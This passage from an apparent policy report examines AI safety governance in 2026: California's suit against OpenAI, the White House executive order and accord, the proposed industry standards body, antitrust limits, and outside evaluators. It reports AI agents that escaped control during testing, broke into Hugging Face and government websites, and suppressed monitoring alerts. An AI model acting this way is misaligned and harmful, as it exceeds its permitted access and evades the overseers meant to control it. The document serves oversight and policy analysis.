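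At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would give immediate notice of future breaches, even if it had only partial information, and supported mandatory reporting. The week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

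California Attorney General Rob Bonta went further, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and suing the company on 16 November. He alleges that it misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

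The two claims rest on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. California can therefore pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though its officials considered the attack too minor to report under SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition protects developers less than they may have expected, because an incident below the reporting threshold can still end up in court.

Bonta cites a figure from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total also depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, so it would be hard to compare with another developer's count. NPR reports that the total was higher than both what OpenAI had disclosed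 publicly and what outside researchers had found. The attorney general's office therefore obtained information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but the orders and possible loss of profits are more serious threats.

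OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. No court has ruled on the claims.

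### Whether lawsuits encourage or deter reporting

California built part of its case on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Hoefer had warned that candid incident reports could become evidence in this way. Lawyers at other developers will probably notice, and some may advise their clients to search less thoroughly or write less down.

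Pusateri's complaint has some merit, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If prosecutors choose their targets by the number of incidents reported, they will punish companies for searching carefully. California answers that it is suing over unsafe testing and misleading statements, not over the act of reporting. That may not reassure a developer deciding whether to disclose, since the report would still help prove the case.

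Concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators already affects what the public can read. METR acknowledged that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

But pressure also seems to have sped up reporting. After the Medicare scandal, OpenAI notified New South Wales within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days in the earlier case. The hearing was days away, which gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to be quick. One prompt report does not show that it will keep reporting this quickly.

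Aviation has a longer history of legally protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though it may still record it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system partly because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take away their licenses.

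A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported mistakes. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from other kinds of events. Legal protection can therefore produce many more reports, but these figures don't measure how much safer flying became.

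The FAA's voluntary disclosure program is a closer model for AI companies than those systems because it protects airlines rather than individuals. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an unintentional violation promptly, before the FAA learns of it, and fixes the problem. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to report the Medicare breach in August, since each week it waited increased the risk that someone else would find the breach first.

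The airline program has also shown how such protection can fail. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections on dozens of aircraft. It had a duty to fix the problem as well as report it, but it kept flying the planes for days, and an FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline knew and accepted it. After whistleblowers exposed this, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

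Aviation also has a narrower protection. US law bars using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence. A comparable rule for AI would let the hacked company seek compensation while making a developer less afraid of a frank analysis of its failures. It would not stop a prosecutor from using the report to decide what to investigate.

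Immunity alone may do little if a company can safely stay silent. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a developer 10 units in lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding it costs 50. If the chance of being caught is 10%, silence costs 5 on average, which is cheaper than disclosure. Reporting would become cheaper if a safe harbor cut the cost of disclosure to 4, or if investigations raised the chance of being caught to 30% and the average cost of silence to 15. Airlines have a good chance of being caught because they operate under inspectors, radar and flight recorders. AI developers hold most of the evidence themselves, so without subpoenas or independent monitoring, a safe harbor would have to be more generous to have the same effect.

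## The White House and the developers, May to December 2026

The federal government already had a way to learn some of what AI developers know about their own models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its access still depends on the companies' consent.

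### CAISI's agreements

Under the agreements, CAISI tests a model and tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to do. In 2025 CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that an attack using the flaws succeeded about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day. The arrangement works well when both sides want to fix a flaw, but it is less useful if they disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, because CAISI cannot delay a release.

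On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The voluntary agreements stayed in place after the change of president, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the developers' partnership with CAISI as evidence that parts of a federal safety system already exist.

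On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave the main work to agencies other than the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Commerce has only a consulting role, and BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes even that as a late addition. A Commerce spokesperson declined to tell Axios why CAISI had no part in the order.

One likely reason is that the order concentrates on hacking, a specialty of the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI's size may be another. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

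### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

The administration considered stricter rules before it settled on a voluntary review. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" to release advanced models, according to the Miami Herald.

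IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes three camps among Trump's advisers, based on Politico's anonymous sources. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because he feared that foreign adversaries could turn models such as Anthropic's Mythos into weapons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, wanted as little regulation as possible. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily, and their position largely prevailed.

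By 21 May, Trump was ready to sign a version of the order with a voluntary review of up to 90 days, and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks each phoned him between the night of 20 May and the next morning, according to Semafor's reporting, relayed in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones. Trump cancelled the signing hours before it was due. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, however, had broadly supported the order.

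The signed order allows up to 30 days for review, 60 fewer than the draft, while industry officials had pushed for 14. The order was weakened mainly in the length of the review, although Tech Times calls it considerably weaker than the original. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. BGR Group found only two notable differences, the shorter review and Commerce's consulting role. A source told Axios that Sacks also secured the voluntary approach and a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. If BGR Group's comparison is right, both were already in the draft, so he must have secured them before the phone calls.

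After the signing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

### What the order covers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The test does not cover help with biological weapons, and it covers a model's tendency to escape control only if that shows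 up as hacking ability.

A developer can take three voluntary steps under the order. It can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. It can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

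The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, although most press accounts describe them as a period before public release. Officials may therefore have more than 30 days before the public gets access. If a company gave a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could start testing in early September, two months before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still follow the order.

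The order does not specify what the government should do if a model performs badly, and it does not require companies to report incidents. It instructs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would do little about an agent that breaks in without anyone intending it to.

Developers also have reasons for caution. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that agencies have to share their assessments only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. Because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for designating a model, a company would also struggle to contest the NSA's decision. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought early testing made sense but worried that an opaque process would let an administration hold back a model for political reasons. He made both points in Engadget's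 *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, before he had seen the final text.

### Pressure behind a voluntary review

Events in June made it harder to call the review voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

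The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Defense Department decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so other developers had reason to see the export controls as a warning.

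OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that the government influenced the launch, because a company has little to gain from inventing a delay. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI agreed. The company had supported government testing before the export controls, and it may have wanted a good relationship with a large customer. Still, the controls changed what bargaining theory calls the no-agreement outcome for any developer. One that refused could no longer count on an ordinary launch, because the Commerce Department might stop it.

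### The framework of 4 August

The order's 60 days ran out on Saturday, 1 August. The following Tuesday, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and presented the finished framework, which the companies accepted. The administration did not plan to publish it.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the terms, based on press reports and a person familiar with the meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review the model, keeping it in a high-security environment, logging who used it and limiting access by the developer's employees.

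Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves little time to fix problems. It also misses the months when a company may be using the model internally. The limit on employee access would cover at most 30 days of that period. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no launch was near.

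In Nolan's account, the administration gave no official reason for its secrecy. The June order made the tests classified, and there is a case for hiding them. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot know who the trusted partners are, how long a review takes or what happens if officials and a company disagree.

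Smaller developers feared that the secrecy would favor the companies that had taken part in the talks. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some think the exclusion could hurt them because customers may prefer models they see as government-approved. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The exclusion also seems odd for safety reasons, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It leaves out Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry US officials, although those companies probably would not have volunteered for an American security review.

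People on both sides of the regulation debate objected to the closed process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Several senators wrote to the administration for information.

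### The accord of 29 September

Trump invited the developers back after the summer's agent incidents and after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September. On 29 September he signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for advanced AI, where the law allowed and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

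The accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full, has four main clauses.

Under the accord's clause on internal controls, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause is broader than the June order because it covers more than cyber capabilities and applies during training as well as after release. Several of the year's break-ins happened too early for a pre-release review to catch them. The accord does not explain how strong a control must be to count as "robust".

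The company will empower **an internal team** to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a same-day *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. A team that can only raise concerns might not have changed that. The accord does not say whether the team can stop a test or a release, or whether it must be separate from the people who build the models.

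An independent external "auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides how its controls should operate, so the auditor could approve weak controls that work as planned. This assessment is similar to the audit in Illinois's law and narrower than the FRONTIER Act's check on whether a developer's standards are good enough.

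A board committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and ensure that the company deals with any problems. The National Law Review says this is useful because a company may have strong financial reasons to release a model despite unresolved risks, and the reports give people outside management the relevant facts. It also notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. The directors may be less independent at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace those who resist him.

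The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but sets no date for the standards or a law.

The accord does not require companies to report incidents to anyone outside the company. Reports go from the team and the auditor to the board, so a company could comply fully and never tell the government or a victim that one of its agents had escaped. The federal guidance issued in October filled part of this gap, but it is also voluntary. The accord does not name auditors, set qualifications for them, or require companies to publish the results. In September it had no dates. It assigns no agency to check compliance and contains no penalties.

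Trump said he preferred self-policing because the models are complex and it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. This is a fair description of the problem, but it is also a reason to doubt that the auditors will accomplish much unless companies give them far more access than the accord promises.

### The December dates

The meeting on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, added some of the missing dates. CNA quotes the White House's statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes it at greater length. The quoted text contains four steps.

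| Step | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed to", in CNA's summary | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed to" | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | "Committed to" | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" | 31 January 2027 |

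Neither "committed to" nor "will aim to" creates a duty that the government can enforce, but the choice of phrase changes what counts as a broken promise. A company will have missed its commitment if it has no minimum standards on 1 February, but it can still say that it tried if its committee has not met.

The statement uses its strongest wording for the step that companies can most easily define for themselves, since it does not say what the minimum standards must contain. Its wording is weakest for the only step that reviews compliance with the accord as a whole. This may be because a company can write a policy in a few weeks but may need longer to appoint and convene independent directors. Even so, companies have left themselves the most leeway on the step where a failure would be easiest to see.

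Some of the deadlines also require less than they seem to. By 31 December the companies must announce when they will introduce the technical controls meant to stop models from entering other systems, but the controls can come later. They must also have hired an auditor by then, a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help shape the standards, though it might then be judging its own advice. The statement sets no date for a first audit.

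Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added "heft" to the accord. The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. The public will be able to see whether each company has announced a roadmap, but the statement does not require companies to name their auditors or prove they have hired them.

The December list of companies has SpaceX where the September accord had xAI. Tech Times reports that Musk's SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so xAI was already part of SpaceX when he signed, and SpaceX is not a new signatory. The name does affect the fourth clause, because if the promise now belongs to SpaceX, its committee would come from the board of a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites. Those directors may know less about AI than xAI's would have.

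### Whether the accord asked too little

The main argument for a quick voluntary accord is that the alternative was probably no federal rule for some time. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI had become obsolete. A pledge could at least start work on audits. If the companies hire auditors by the end of 2026, they will have them a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The accord, which Zuckerberg called "a start", also includes him and Musk, who had both helped stop the 90-day review in May.

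The National Law Review also defends its design by arguing that detailed technical rules may soon become outdated, whereas a duty to have controls, test them independently and report to the board could survive changes in technology. Banks and public companies already work this way. Legislators could later turn the clauses into law and add standards for auditors, and the signatories would find it awkward to call the requirements impractical after promising to meet them.

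The opposing argument is that the government asked for less than the companies had offered. Anthropic had already promised embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access to its models, data and staff, while the accord requires only an unspecified partnership with an auditor. OpenAI's blueprint called for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to safety requirements. Only the audits appear in the accord. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not spell out, so the government could not simply have copied them into a one-page text.

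The accord lacks a limit that all six signatories had accepted in the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia joined late. They had promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Under the accord, a company whose auditor finds serious faults must have them fixed, but may keep training or selling the model in the meantime. The accord does add things that the Seoul commitments lacked, especially a firm promise to hire an outside auditor.

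The least willing company also had to sign the accord, but that does not explain why the government made no separate, stronger agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord may even weaken their position, since a competitor can now claim to meet the official standard without matching their promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

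"Voluntary" means different things in the two White House documents of 2026. A developer that refuses a security review has to consider that it may face export controls, as Anthropic did. The administration has not threatened companies with anything comparable for failing to hire an auditor. It has pushed hardest to see and delay models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and has applied much less pressure to find out how well companies control them.

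### Could the FTC enforce a broken pledge?

The accord has no penalties of its own, but breaking it could violate other laws. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This can cover voluntary promises. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of violating privacy principles it had publicly agreed to follow under a voluntary US-EU program. Google settled, and the next year it paid $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of breaking the settlement.

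The accord could support a similar case. It says the controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a company could not easily claim that its promises were never meant for consumers. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

Most other failures would be harder to pursue. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined the word. Missing a date does not prove deception, since the company may have sincerely meant to meet it. The phrase "will aim to" makes that defense easier. The December wording comes from a White House statement, so a company could deny having made the promise in those terms. Even if the FTC won, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and penalties follow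 only if the company violates it.

The FTC might also be reluctant to sue. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency would be unlikely to defy him by bringing a case over his own accord. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But the FTC was already investigating several developers.

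State attorneys general can act without the president's support. Most states have their own laws against deceptive business practices, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on claims that the company misled the public about safety. Investors could also apply pressure. SpaceX and Anthropic both prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company that falsely tells investors it has an independent auditor can be sued, whatever the accord allows.

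## The developers' own standards body and outside evaluators

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. Some of them had already been exchanging safety information for more than a year through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another about flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The agreement is between the companies, so it gives governments and the public no right to the information.

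In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that competitors were training models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. This was the clearest reported use of the forum that year, and it had little to do with accidents. All three companies stand to lose business to distillation, so they had a commercial reason to help one another.

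It is much less clear whether any member warned the others about agents that escape from tests. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, which dated back to April, only after the Hugging Face attack. Members cannot warn each other about a problem until one of them notices it.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American organization to test the most powerful AI models before their release, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The industry would pay most of the cost, which would be high because the organization would need leading experts and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat reports that Hassabis suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulator modeled on FINRA.

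FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokers. It writes rules for them, examines their conduct, and can fine or expel them. The brokers finance it, mainly through fees, but its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its decisions, and can discipline FINRA itself.

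In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for doing too little about dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. Many of them had followed an informal convention that kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at their customers' expense. The predecessor agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight at first. They were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the plan for a federally supervised body stalled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies then decided to go ahead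 without the government. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises, according to ETV Bharat. The companies approached two possible leaders: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.

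On 15 September, OpenAI said only that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body, although some headlines give the impression that the body already exists. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies aimed to launch it at the end of the year or in early 2027.

The companies were also still considering whether SAFA should test models itself. If it did, it would need the money and computing power that Hassabis described, and its staff would see competing companies' secrets. If it only wrote standards, outside groups would do the testing, but SAFA could still influence the results by choosing which auditors to certify.

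Reports of the plan describe no enforcement powers. A private body cannot force a developer to join, so Meta, whose chief executive opposes common oversight, could stay out. FINRA's members have no such choice. Without a counterpart to the SEC, nobody would be responsible for stepping in if SAFA were too lenient with its founders.

### What antitrust law allows

Rivals that set standards together risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention, for instance, led the Justice Department to bring an antitrust case and the SEC to take action against the dealers' self-regulator.

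Developers usually take little antitrust risk when they share technical safety information. In 2014 the federal antitrust authorities stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, because such information is technical and does not reveal prices or business plans. By the same reasoning, developers can probably tell one another how an agent escaped from a test. Exchanging release dates or planned prices would be much riskier.

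Developers have also tested one another's products without reported legal trouble. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which each company ran its own tests on the other's public models, so neither had to show its rival an unreleased product. They tested for tendencies such as flattering users, preserving themselves and helping people misuse them. Both companies published their findings at the same time.

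If three developers agreed to wait 90 days between finishing a model and selling it, their customers would get better models later, and none of the three would have to fear that another would release first. A court could regard this joint slowdown as a limit on output even if everyone involved sincerely feared an accident. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

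This explains why some developers might want a waiver. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. A company that wants only common tests and a shared incident-report form has a good case that it needs no waiver, since companies in many industries already write safety standards together.

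As a middle course, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge them. A favorable answer covers only the conduct they described, and it does not stop customers or competitors from suing. A waiver from Congress could give full protection, but legislators would first have to decide how much the companies may agree on.

A government-ordered slowdown avoids most of the problem, because the companies have not agreed to anything among themselves. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for one. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of frontier developers' staff. If her guess is right, the large majority of their colleagues did not sign, though some of them may have agreed with the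 letter.

### Whether common standards protect the largest companies

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

One concern is that audit costs would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% from one that earns $100 million. The content of a standard can matter even more. If SAFA's founders based the required tests on their own methods, they would comply from the first day, while a competitor with different but equally good methods would have to change them.

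Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to such conduct, even though the association's code had a genuine safety purpose.

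Defenders of common standards can reply that the heaviest duties need not apply to small companies. California and the FRONTIER Act both use revenue or spending thresholds, and SAFA could do the same. They can also note that Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since it scored lowest in the 2025 comparison of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Neither reply addresses the complaint about who writes the rules. SAFA could better address it by giving smaller developers and outside experts votes, and by letting companies appeal to someone other than their competitors, as FINRA's members can appeal to the SEC.

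### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents acting against their developers' wishes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two to make models safer.

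The first of his three steps was to embed evaluators in each company. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third, coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

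Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better if embedded evaluators could verify compliance. Verification addresses the problem, in Fearon's account of bargaining, of enforcing an agreement after the parties reach it. A company that slows down to test its models loses money if its competitors only pretend to do the same. An evaluator inside each company could tell the others whether it was keeping the agreement without showing them its code.

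The same arrangement creates a new risk for the companies. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* cites Reuters' reporting that developers worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This worry is plausible because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sam Altman replied on X that employee-like access for independent evaluators was a good idea and that OpenAI would provide it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's November follow-up essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes one way such imitation happens. He asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he writes, the other companies usually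 became more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can spread a safety practice, though a competitor may promise it more readily than adopt it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge and on the day California sued the company. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, so the lawsuit probably did not cause the agreements.

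ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Each evaluator gets different access for a different task.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
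| METR | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behavior after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
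| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries many solutions and earns rewards for good ones. METR may decide what to look for in the training run and how to test it. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a broader study of the company's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

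These terms fall well short of employee-like access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

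OpenAI also said the projects support its commitments under the White House accord. They may, but Altman had promised more than the accord requires. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep his promise. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, including Wang, think the company has retreated from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

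### How Anthropic's arrangement differs

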